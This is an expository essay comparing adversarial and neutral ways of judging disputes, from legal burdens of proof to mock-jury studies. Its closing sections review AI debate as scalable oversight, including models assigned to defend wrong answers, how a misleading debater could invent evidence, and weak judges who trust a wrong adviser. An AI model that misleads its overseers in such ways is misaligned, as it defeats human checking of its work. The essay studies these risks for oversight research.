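Richard Gaskins argued in a 1992 book that public debate increasingly relies on a single tactic, which he summed up as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Each side claims the benefit of the doubt and demands proof from the other. Garver's (1994) review of the book, also titled *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse*, illustrates this with abortion. One side says that since nobody knows when life begins, the law should assume it begins at conception. The other side starts from the same ignorance and concludes that people should decide for themselves. Reyes and Holt can do this too, since nobody has proved whether the crack will keep growing or stop.

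Gaskins thought that lawyers had perfected the tactic and that courts let burdens shift quite freely. Allen replied that this misdescribes both the theory and the practice. Burdens rarely shift at trial, and when they do, it is nearly always because of pre-existing rules. Lawyers can argue that a case fits an existing category, but they can't invent a new one to suit their client.

Gaskins also suggested that *res ipsa loquitur* helps murky cases reach juries, who then favour the suffering plaintiff. Allen answered with figures from federal trials between 1978 and 1985. Plaintiffs won only 38 percent of medical malpractice cases, where lawyers use the doctrine relatively often. Plaintiffs suing former students over unpaid loans won 84 percent, although a jury might be expected to sympathise with the students. These figures reveal little about bias, because parties settle many disputes before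 trial and the remaining ones aren't typical. Allen's point about fixed rules is stronger, but it applies only to courts. An official holding an improvised hearing has no such rules, so Gaskins's worry seems justified there.

The obvious remedy is to copy the courts and announce the burden and standard of proof before either engineer speaks. Walton's example of a dry cleaner shows why this works. A customer says the cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner has no record of it. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she delivered the dress. She couldn't win by arguing that the cleaner had failed to prove she didn't. Both arguments appeal to missing evidence, and the cleaner's is acceptable only because the burden of proof was on the customer.

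Gaskins believed that burden-shifting works best when nobody draws attention to it, but Garver thought that such arguments might survive scrutiny. He also thought people might find it easier to negotiate over who has to prove what than over who has which rights. Reyes and Holt, for example, might agree on Monday that whoever has the maintenance records should speak first, even if they agree on nothing about the crack.

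### Should the burden ever be uneven?

Some philosophers doubt that one side should ever have to prove more than the other when the only aim is to find the truth. Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that uneven burdens of proof are legitimate much less often than people suppose. If everyone should believe a claim exactly as strongly as the evidence supports it, a rule that favours one answer seems unjustified.

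*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* replies that people confuse the requirement to *possess* good enough evidence for their beliefs with the requirement to *provide* it to others. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct normally needn't give evidence, while someone who denies it should. Both need good reasons for their beliefs, but asking for proof of extinction would waste everyone's time. The paper therefore agrees with Dare and Kingsbury about possessing evidence when truth is the only goal, but holds that uneven duties to provide evidence are common and useful because they make discussion more efficient.

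The paper also accepts that someone should have stronger evidence to take a serious risk than to avoid it. The official should apply that standard when deciding whether to close the bridge, but should estimate the girder's condition without favouring either engineer. The official can ask Reyes to speak first because Reyes has the records, think it 85 percent likely that the bridge is safe, and still close it because 85 percent isn't enough. Lowering the estimate to 50 percent out of caution would count the danger twice, because the standard for keeping the bridge open already accounts for it.

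### Letting the judge return no verdict

The official could order another test before deciding. Suppose the test will settle the matter and counts as a loss of 0.5, on the scale where leaving an unsafe bridge open is a loss of 9 and closing a safe one is a loss of 1. If the bridge has less than a 50 percent chance of being safe, closing it has the lowest expected loss, because that loss is below 0.5. If the chance is above about 94 percent (1 − 0.5 ÷ 9), leaving it open has the lowest expected loss. Between those figures, the official should order the test.

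Waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than

*C*₁ × *C*₂ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂),

which is 0.9 in this example. That is the expected cost of deciding immediately when the official is exactly at the 90 percent threshold, where the decision is hardest. If the test costs more than that, or is unlikely to settle anything, the official should decide now.

Allowing a test can keep some true but complicated claims from being rejected. If Reyes's argument leaves the official 83 percent confident, the official would close the bridge if forced to decide, but a test would give Reyes a chance to be proved right. Allowing a test also reduces the reward for impenetrable arguments, since they lead to a test instead of a victory.

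But the bridge has to be either open or closed until the result comes in. Reyes gains from every delay if it stays open, and Holt gains if it closes, so one of them always has a reason to make the dispute impossible to resolve. For centuries, Scottish juries could return a third verdict, "not proven", but the accused went free just as after "not guilty", so the burden stayed with the prosecution. The official could weaken the incentive to stall by setting a date for the test and imposing a temporary weight limit that neither engineer wanted. If the test was inconclusive, the official would still have to decide against one of them.

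## Do contests between human experts work better than neutral inquiry?

An official who orders a new test is investigating as well as listening to the engineers. Legal systems differ on how much a judge should investigate. In adversarial procedure, the tradition in English-speaking countries, the parties find and present the evidence, and the judge bases the decision on it. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the judge takes an active part in gathering the evidence. Similarly, the bridge official could hear Reyes and Holt argue, or send an independent inspector to find out what they know. Researchers have compared the two approaches in the laboratory since the early 1970s.

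### How hard advocates search

Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates predicts that people paid to win for one side will look harder for evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had tested a similar claim long before. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in the case of a man who stabbed another in a tavern fight and pleaded self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were advocates, whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the result.

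The researchers also varied the share of facts favouring each side. Advocates facing other advocates bought an average of 27.5 facts when a quarter of the facts helped their client and 17.0 when three quarters did. Neutral students working with other neutral students averaged between 19.0 and 23.5. Advocates bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when most of the facts were against their client.

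Advocates passed on almost no facts that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly the same mix they had found. The table shows the balance of facts that reached the judge.

| Facts available (for side A – for side B) | Two neutral students | Advocate for A, one neutral student | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

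The difference in effort is enough to explain the last figure. Side A's advocate buys 27.5 facts, a quarter of them helpful, and so has about 7 to show. The opponent buys 17, three quarters of them helpful, and has about 13. Side A therefore supplies about 35 percent of the facts the judge sees. If both had bought 20 facts, they would have shown 5 and 15, and the judge would have seen the true balance of one to three.

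Whether this counts as a distortion depends on why side A was behind. Suppose the first few tests on the girder happen to favour Reyes, but the tests as a whole are evenly split. Holt's extra searching then corrects for an unlucky start, while two neutral inspectors would have reported the misleading early results as they found them. If the early tests were representative, the same searching makes a weak case look stronger than it is. A judge who sides with whoever has most of the facts would make the same decision whether that share was 64 or 75 percent, but a judge who required at least 70 percent would not.

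Pairs of advocates didn't give the judge more facts than pairs of neutral students did. They presented 18 or 19 different facts between them, compared with about 20 for the neutral pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. The most lopsided arrangement was an advocate paired with a neutral student, which favoured the advocate's side whatever the facts were. An official who hears Reyes argue for the bridge and then asks an impartial inspector for a balanced report has set up this same arrangement.

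Lind and colleagues measured what evidence reached the judge, not whether the judge decided correctly. The students in their experiment also bought facts that nobody could alter, whereas real lawyers can influence evidence as they collect it. In two other experiments, about a hundred people watched a film of a fight, spoke to a lawyer, and testified a week later. The testimony of those who spoke to a partisan lawyer tended to favour that lawyer's client, and this affected what people who hadn't seen the film believed about the fight.

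Judges can be biased too. In an earlier experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave people a reason to expect a particular verdict before they heard the evidence. This expectation influenced them less when two people presented the two sides than when one person presented everything. A second speaker may therefore reduce the bias of an official who is already leaning toward keeping the bridge open, even if that speaker has found nothing new.

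### Who knows what to ask

In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures expose a fact that one party wants to hide. That party deserved to lose, and the fact would show it. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions and the parties were only witnesses.

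When the other party had no idea what the hidden fact was, the inquisitorial version exposed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party had a clue, the result reversed. The bridge example suggests why. If Reyes is withholding a bad test result and Holt has heard that a laboratory visited in March, Holt knows what to ask. If Holt has heard nothing, letting Holt control the questions has no obvious advantage, and the official may do better by questioning everyone.

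Shin predicted that when the fact stays hidden no matter who asks the questions, adversarial procedure is more accurate, because a judge can draw conclusions from the better-informed party's silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested this prediction with the same experiments and found the opposite. Referees who had done the questioning decided more accurately, while referees who had only listened tended to split the disputed amount equally. The people in the experiments were apparently not as good at interpreting silence as Shin assumes an arbitrator to be. Splitting the difference is also a poor option for an official who must either open a bridge or close it.

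Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, explain mathematically why neither approach is always better. They assume that rivals each show their most favourable evidence, while a neutral investigator averages a sample. Suppose there are ten readings of how much the crack has grown, each wrong by up to 5 millimetres in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Reyes shows the lowest reading, Holt shows the highest, and the official takes the midpoint. The typical error is about 0.6 millimetres, compared with 0.9 for an inspector who averages all ten. But if the errors follow a bell curve with the same overall spread, the inspector's typical error is still 0.9 millimetres and the midpoint's rises to 1.2, because a bell curve occasionally produces an extreme reading, which one of the engineers will always show. Kobayashi and Froeb also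 assume that the rivals know more than the investigator, which this example leaves out.

Contests also cost money. Economists influenced by Gordon Tullock, a critic of adversarial courts, treat a trial as an auction in which both sides pay their bids and the higher bidder wins. A judge who investigates gives a head start to the side that is in the right. If 100 units are at stake and both sides bid as well as they can, the results are as follows.

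| Head start for the side in the right | Chance that it wins | Total spending by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 40 | 58% | 60 |
| 80 | 82% | 20 |

In laboratory versions of this game, players did spend less under the more inquisitorial rules, and defendants who had been careful won more often. Players also settled fewer disputes before trial. But the model assumes the judge's inquiry always helps the right side. An official who can't follow a fatigue calculation might give Reyes the head start.

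### What laypeople take from opposing experts

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, used multiple-choice mathematics problems so that the right answer would be known. Two of the 324 student participants at a time saw the answer and acted as "experts". One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew about these incentives but not which expert had which. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers or leave the problem blank, and they won 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

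In the simplest version, each expert only named an answer. In others, the experts faced a penalty for lying, or the experimenter sometimes replaced false answers with true ones. In another, each expert had three turns to give reasons and reply to the other. The table compares the listeners with people who worked alone.

| What the experts faced | Rise in chance of a correct answer (percentage points) | Rise in earnings per problem (cents) |
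|---|---|---|
| Opponent only | 14 | 6 |
| Opponent and exchange of reasons | 44 | 13 |
| Opponent and $1 penalty for lying | 51 | 23 |
| Opponent and $15 penalty for lying | 56 | 29 |

When the only addition was an opposing expert, the gains were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Most of the benefit came when both experts gave the same answer, which listeners could usually trust because there were only two occasions when both lied. When the experts disagreed, listeners had only the two answers and no basis for choosing between them.

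The exchange of reasons is the closest of these conditions to a debate. Listeners did much better with it, although it didn't make the experts more honest. The expert paid to help always told the truth, and the one paid to mislead always lied. The improvement is some of the clearest evidence that argument between opponents can help people who don't know whom to trust. But the first column counts a blank as a wrong answer, so part of the rise may come from people being more willing to answer. Measured by earnings, reasons helped about half as much as the largest penalty. These problems are also easier to judge than a dispute about metal fatigue, because a student can check a line of algebra once somebody points to it.

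The $1 penalty worked surprisingly well, making experts truthful about as effectively as the $15 one even though the misleading expert could typically gain up to $5.50 by lying. But the experimenter knew the answers and could fine every lie, which nobody at the bridge hearing could do. In a later paper, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing testimony alone didn't bring unsophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones.

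Mock-jury experiments use material that is harder to check. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews three decades of this work. In one of the main experiments, published in 2008, Kovera and Lora Levett had people read a trial transcript in which an expert for the defence relied on either sound or flawed research. Some people also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in some versions criticised the first expert's methods.

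The opposing expert made people doubt the defence expert and convict more often, whether the research was sound or flawed and whether or not the opponent discussed its methods. The participants became more sceptical of experts in general without getting better at spotting bad science.

Jurors can become more sceptical without getting better at telling sound studies from flawed ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all expert studies are flawed, and jurors believe 60 percent of the sound ones and 60 percent of the flawed ones. They judge half of the studies correctly. If an opponent reduces both figures to 40 percent, they still judge half correctly. To be right 70 percent of the time, they would need to believe, say, 70 percent of sound studies and 30 percent of flawed ones. In an experiment that used only flawed studies, the general rise in scepticism would look like a success.

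Some of the more encouraging results have that problem. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, a defence expert successfully explained the limits of invalid testimony about hair comparison, while instructions from the judge had no effect. In a larger experiment with 1,716 people, a defence expert reduced confidence in fingerprint evidence by explaining how errors happen, and reduced it further by reporting that the print was unusable or came from someone else. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science centre at Iowa State University, concludes from the fingerprint study that such testimony can be more reliable than cross-examination. Both experiments show that a rebuttal persuades people, but not that it persuades them less when the original expert is right.

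Cross-examination has a mixed record. Kovera reports that well-informed questions helped mock jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, but not that a test was unreliable or didn't measure what it was supposed to. *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) reports that cross-examination made jurors less certain about firearms evidence, and that further questions from the expert's own side didn't restore their certainty. This is worrying because some honest experts will also stumble under hostile questions. In one theoretical model, allowing cross-examination without a chance to repair the damage tends to increase errors. The law usually provides that chance, but jurors may not take the expert's further answers into account.

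Judges and lawyers, like jurors, can fail to tell sound research from flawed research. When Kovera and a colleague gave judges a description of a psychologist's study, the judges were as willing to admit it with serious flaws as without them. Of the lawyers who saw the same material, 95 percent said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the study. The lawyers questioned the sound version about as often as the flawed ones. A lay judge running a neutral inquiry may therefore miss the same problems as a lay jury, and a lawyer without scientific training may not know which questions to ask.

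Jurors did become better at telling good evidence from bad when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to walk them through the flaws and explain why those flaws undermined the conclusion. Holt might help the official more by laying the two inspection reports side by side and pointing to the figures than by saying that Reyes's method is unsound.

### Should an expert turn up at all?

Scientists sometimes refuse public debates because appearing beside someone who denies well-established findings might make that person look credible. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested this worry in *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019). Across six experiments, 1,773 participants encountered a speaker who attacked, for example, vaccination. A defender of the science then gave no rebuttal, corrected the facts, exposed the speaker's rhetorical techniques,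 or did both.

People's attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated suffered most when nobody answered the speaker. Correcting the facts and exposing the techniques each reduced the damage, and Schmid and Betsch found no sign that doing both worked better. They also didn't find that rebuttals backfired, even among groups they expected to be resistant. But a rebuttal generally didn't undo all the harm, so they thought an expert should stay away if that would make the organisers cancel the event, and attend if it would go ahead anyway.

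Exposing a speaker's rhetorical techniques worked in these experiments, which is promising for a judge who can't follow the facts. One such technique is demanding impossible certainty. If Reyes says that nobody should close the bridge until Holt can prove the exact day it will fail, the official doesn't need to know engineering to see that the demand is unreasonable. However, the speaker who denied the science was always wrong in these experiments. Reyes could also accuse Holt of picking convenient studies, and the official would have to know the literature to tell whether the accusation was fair.

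### The objection that contests distort inquiry

In *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983), the philosopher Janice Moulton criticised the adversary method, in which philosophers test a view by exposing it to the strongest opposition they can find. She objected to treating this as the only good way to evaluate ideas, and argued that it narrows the questions people ask. An argument meant to defeat an opponent has to start from what that opponent will accept, so it may leave out whatever the two sides never thought to dispute. The method also favours isolated claims, which a single counterexample can defeat, over whole systems of ideas that people have to judge by how well they make sense of experience. Moulton also thought it encourages people to mistake aggression for ability.

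The first of these problems could arise in the bridge case. Reyes and Holt might argue all week about the crack because they disagree about it, while the real danger is a corroded bearing that neither has mentioned. An inspector asked to find out whether the bridge is safe might look at the bearing. Getting better at picking the winner of the debate would not help the official discover it.

Trudy Govier, another philosopher, later replied to criticisms of this kind by separating disagreement from hostility. Anyone who holds a view is committed to thinking that people who deny it are mistaken, so some opposition is unavoidable, but arguers can avoid rudeness and the desire to humiliate. This reply answers the complaint about aggression better than the complaint about narrow questions, since two polite engineers could still overlook the bearing.

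The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a stronger defence in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argue that people are lazy and biased when they look for reasons to support their own view, but much more demanding when they assess other people's. When two people argue, each therefore finds weaknesses that the other would miss. Mercier and Sperber cite research on a logic puzzle that about one person in ten solves alone, but about three quarters of small groups solve after discussing it.

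But members of those groups could change their minds and recognise the right answer once somebody explained it. Mercier and Sperber expect the division of work to succeed when people disagree but share an interest in the truth. This is a better argument for private discussion than for judged debate, as is Alexander's defence of logical argument.

### Between contest and inquiry

Several procedures are meant to let experts criticize each other without the incentive to win by any means. Australian courts widely used one called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report listing what they agree and disagree about. They then testify together. The judge leads the discussion, and the experts can question each other directly.

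This fits the finding of Block and his colleagues that it helps if the person asking the questions already knows something about the matter. Holt knows which of Reyes's assumptions to ask about, and a lawyer probably doesn't. The procedure could also limit the influence of demeanour, which worried Brewer, because the judge sees how each expert handles a question from a competent rival. But a confident expert could dominate a shy one. Judges who have used the procedure often praise it, but their approval doesn't show that it leads to more correct decisions. *Expert Evidence*, a page from Kovera's research group, describes experiments on concurrent testimony but reports no results yet.

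A court can also appoint its own expert. The economist Kim sees a trade-off, since experts hired by rival parties have strong reasons both to produce evidence and to distort it. The distortion is worse when one party has more money than the other. American experts who work for defendants charge at least 36 percent more per hour than those who work for plaintiffs, and have more prestigious academic backgrounds. Appointing an expert removes this imbalance but may leave the judge with a single adviser.

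American federal judges have had clear authority to appoint experts since 1975 but seldom do. In a survey Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published in 1993, about four in five said they had never appointed one. The best-known exception came in 1996, when Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to assess claims that silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. After two years, they reported that the research did not support the claims. A panel reduces the risk of relying on one person, but few disputes justify two years of work by four scientists.

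The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed keeping the contest but changing the judges. In his "science court", which he first outlined in 1967, advocates for each side would list the factual claims they considered important. Any claim the other side accepted would stand. The advocates would argue about the rest, with cross-examination, before scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. These judges would report only on the facts and leave policy to elected officials.

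For the bridge, this would mean asking three aircraft engineers to hear Reyes and Holt. They would understand fatigue calculations without belonging to either engineer's professional circle. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from policy so cleanly, because choosing which facts to examine can favour one side. In 1976 an American government task force recommended testing the idea, but the science court never became an established institution, so there is no record of verdicts to compare with later evidence.

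In an adversarial collaboration, a term popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, opponents design a study together instead of arguing about existing evidence. They often have a neutral colleague as arbiter, and ideally agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people, so each had been partly right, as Mill thought was usual.

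Such agreement isn't guaranteed. In 2025, a large collaboration reported a test of two theories of consciousness that used recordings of brain activity from 256 people. Supporters of both theories had committed to predictions in advance. Some predictions of each theory succeeded and others failed, and the dispute continued. But outsiders could at least compare the results with each side's predictions, which takes less expertise than assessing the theories.

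Holt and Reyes could do the same by agreeing on how much crack growth would mean closing the bridge, then having a sensor measure the crack for a month. The method needs time and two experts willing to risk being wrong in public, and an expert whose client is paying for a particular answer may be unwilling to take that risk.

### A $100,000 debate about Covid-19

The dispute between Saar Wilf and Peter Miller over the origin of Covid-19 received an unusually thorough hearing. Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle controversial questions by assigning probabilities to each piece of evidence. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on a debate about it. Miller, who had researched the subject independently, accepted and argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals to people.

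They agreed on two judges with scientific training and held three rounds, each on a different aspect of the question. Yuri Deigin spoke for Rootclaim in the second, on the genetic evidence. The debaters exchanged slides ten days before each round and answered written questions from the judges and each other two days before it. Each round opened with a statement of about 90 minutes from each side, followed by shorter exchanges and more questions from the judges. Scott Alexander, who wrote about the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, watched 15 hours of it. In February 2024, both judges decided for Miller.

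The format addressed several problems with ordinary debates. Advance notice made it harder to win by surprise. The long rounds gave each side time to answer a list of weak claims, and the judges could ask about anything they didn't understand. The judges also knew more science than an ordinary juror, which makes the case closer to Kantrowitz's court than to the official's hearing. But the debaters were well-prepared enthusiasts rather than leading virologists, so either side may have missed arguments that a specialist would have made.

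Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed Rootclaim's loss partly on how the two sides used numbers. He said Rootclaim had deliberately given cautious probabilities, while Miller's were extreme. He thought that when the judges couldn't tell who was right about a piece of evidence, they settled somewhere between the two figures, which favoured the more extreme one.

A judge who splits the difference between two experts could end up favouring the one who makes more extreme claims. Suppose Wilf says a piece of evidence favours a laboratory leak by 5 to 1, and Miller says it favours a natural origin by 100 to 1. A judge who can't decide between them and takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale will favour a natural origin by the square root of 100 ÷ 5, or about 4.5 to 1. After six independent pieces of evidence like this, the judge will favour a natural origin by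 8,000 to 1, even if none of them really pointed either way.

This may not have happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander wrote that Miller had convinced him the most extreme odds were entirely a joke, and apologised for presenting them misleadingly. Barnes and Christiano's logarithmic scoring would discourage real exaggeration, but it works only if someone eventually learns the correct answer, and the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed.

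For the same reason, the verdict can't show whether the debate worked. Even if Miller was right, he may have won for some reason other than the judges recognising the better evidence. If he was wrong, the debate failed despite its careful format. Test debates on questions with known answers could show how far to trust such a verdict, but no one has held enough of them in this format. The two judges' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because both heard the same arguments from the same two sides.

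Official inquiries have not produced a single answer either. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a laboratory-related origin was more likely. In June 2025, a scientific advisory group to the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared information the group had requested. That information included Wuhan laboratory records, which Wilf and Miller did not have either.

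## Does an opponent help when the experts are AI systems?

Unlike the Covid-19 debate, experiments with AI debaters can use questions with known answers. Researchers hide the answers from the judge and count how often the judge is right. They can replace a skilled debater with a weaker one and leave everything else unchanged, which would be hard to do with people. They can also run far more debates. Michael and colleagues took about seven months to collect 413 sessions with human judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as both judges and debaters, and called them about 5 million times.

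### Questions about a hidden text

The first experiments used people in place of AI experts, and their arguments didn't help the judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments and again found no improvement.

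Michael and colleagues used the same collection of reading questions but let the judge continue the debate for as long as it seemed useful. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each genuine quotation so the judge could trust it. This time the opponent helped, at least when the debaters were human. Human debates also took fewer rounds than sessions with a single adviser, an average of 2.7 compared with 4.0, and the judge saw only 3.5 percent of the story.

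GPT-4 did worse as a debater mainly because it was poor at finding evidence, and an opponent who knows the whole story helps little if the judge never sees the relevant passage. In each round, the two GPT-4 debaters showed the judge about a third as much new quoted text as two human debaters did, and 35 percent of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

Khan and colleagues got better results from a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. The table repeats the accuracies given earlier for human judges and adds results with AI judges.

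| Debaters | Judges | No expert | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI experts were. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Extra skill helped both debaters, but it helped the one with the right answer more. A single adviser defending a wrong answer could use the same skill with no opponent to point out the errors. This is some of the best evidence that the side with the right answer has an advantage in debate, although it comes from one kind of question.

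Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. Their debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their judges were that model and three weaker ones. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better on these tasks with debate than alone. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate on the text-only questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. More persuasive debaters still improved accuracy, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

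The largest gains therefore came when debaters could quote something the judge couldn't see. An opponent helps there for the reason Milgrom and Roberts gave. Holt can produce the inspection report that Reyes left out. But an official who could read the whole report would usually do better to read it. Khan and colleagues' AI judge was right 92.5 percent of the time when it could read the story. They also warn that without verified quotations, a misleading debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

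These results are less encouraging for a dispute about a calculation the official can already see. Holt has no hidden passage to reveal and must get the official to understand what is wrong with the calculation.

### Did the single adviser have a fair chance?

Debate beat a single adviser in all nine of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' tasks, including those where it was barely better than no help. But they used the standard design, in which the adviser is wrong half the time, and they acknowledge that this probably made it too easy for debate to win.

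To find out how much it mattered, the researchers took the sessions in which the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen and compared them with debates in which one side defended its own choice and the other had to oppose it. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88 percent of the hidden-text questions, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of those with images.

On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall with a free adviser than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and weaker judges did better with the adviser. But judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debates, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones.

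Two procedures with the same accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Suppose Reyes calls 100 bridges safe and is right about 84 of them. If an official always believes Reyes, 84 decisions are right and 16 unsafe bridges stay open. Suppose instead that Holt argues against every claim, and the official rejects 9 of the 16 wrong claims and 9 of the 84 right ones. The official still makes 84 right decisions (75 safe bridges left open and 9 unsafe ones closed), but only 7 unsafe bridges stay open. If we score harm as before, with 9 for leaving an unsafe bridge open and 1 for closing a safe one, the total falls from 144 to 72.

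Forcing an adviser to defend wrong answers doesn't always favour debate, though. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, but only 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell, but a judge who caught no lie couldn't be sure there wasn't one. If the adviser had been right nine times in ten and these rates had stayed the same, judges would have been right only about 75 percent of the time (0.9 × 74 + 0.1 × 87). But judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably have trusted it more.

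Comparing debate with a single adviser also changes two things at once, because a debate gives the judge both sides of the case and lets the experts answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated these by adding a condition in which two advisers argued for opposite answers without responding to each other.

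| Questions | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Most of the gain came from hearing the other side. Being able to reply added only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. The official might get much of the benefit of a debate by reading separate reports from Reyes and Holt, though letting them reply to each other may help more when the question is hard.

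### When a judge can use a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both features that had made debate look effective. The judge could see the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. A proposer model answered a question and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the single-adviser condition, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic.

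The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. They were hard enough that the judge often couldn't solve them. The researchers could check a program by running it on hidden tests, and a puzzle answer by comparing it with the correct grid.

They scored the judge with a measure called macro-F1. For right answers, the formula is

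F1 = 2 × correct approvals ÷ (2 × correct approvals + wrong approvals + wrong rejections).

The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, with approvals and rejections swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves them all is 74 percent accurate but scores 0.85 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.43.

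The researchers tested five pairs of models, with the stronger model arguing and the weaker one judging. The first column of figures in the table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score on a 100-point scale. The last two columns come from a review of the judges' correct verdicts and show how often the judge had worked through the answer itself.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
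|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and had no detectable effect on the last two. Where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers hardly changed.

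Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All five critics were better at judging answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was only about as good at judging answers as the judge was alone. If Holt is no better than the official at spotting a bad fatigue calculation, hearing from Holt won't help.

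The second condition is that the judge must check the criticism instead of just reporting it. When a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, a good judge works out what the program does with that input. The two judges that didn't benefit often skipped this step and just summarised the criticism. The smaller gpt-oss model checked the answer far less often when it had a critic. An official could make the same mistake by writing down that Holt disputes line 40 of the calculation without looking at that line.

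Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and failed in both of the others, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Even the judges that benefited did only about as well as their critics, so the experiment doesn't show that checking works better than copying the critic's opinion. Checking would matter more with a critic who might be lying. These critics were free to agree with the proposer, which made them more like a second opinion than an opponent determined to win.

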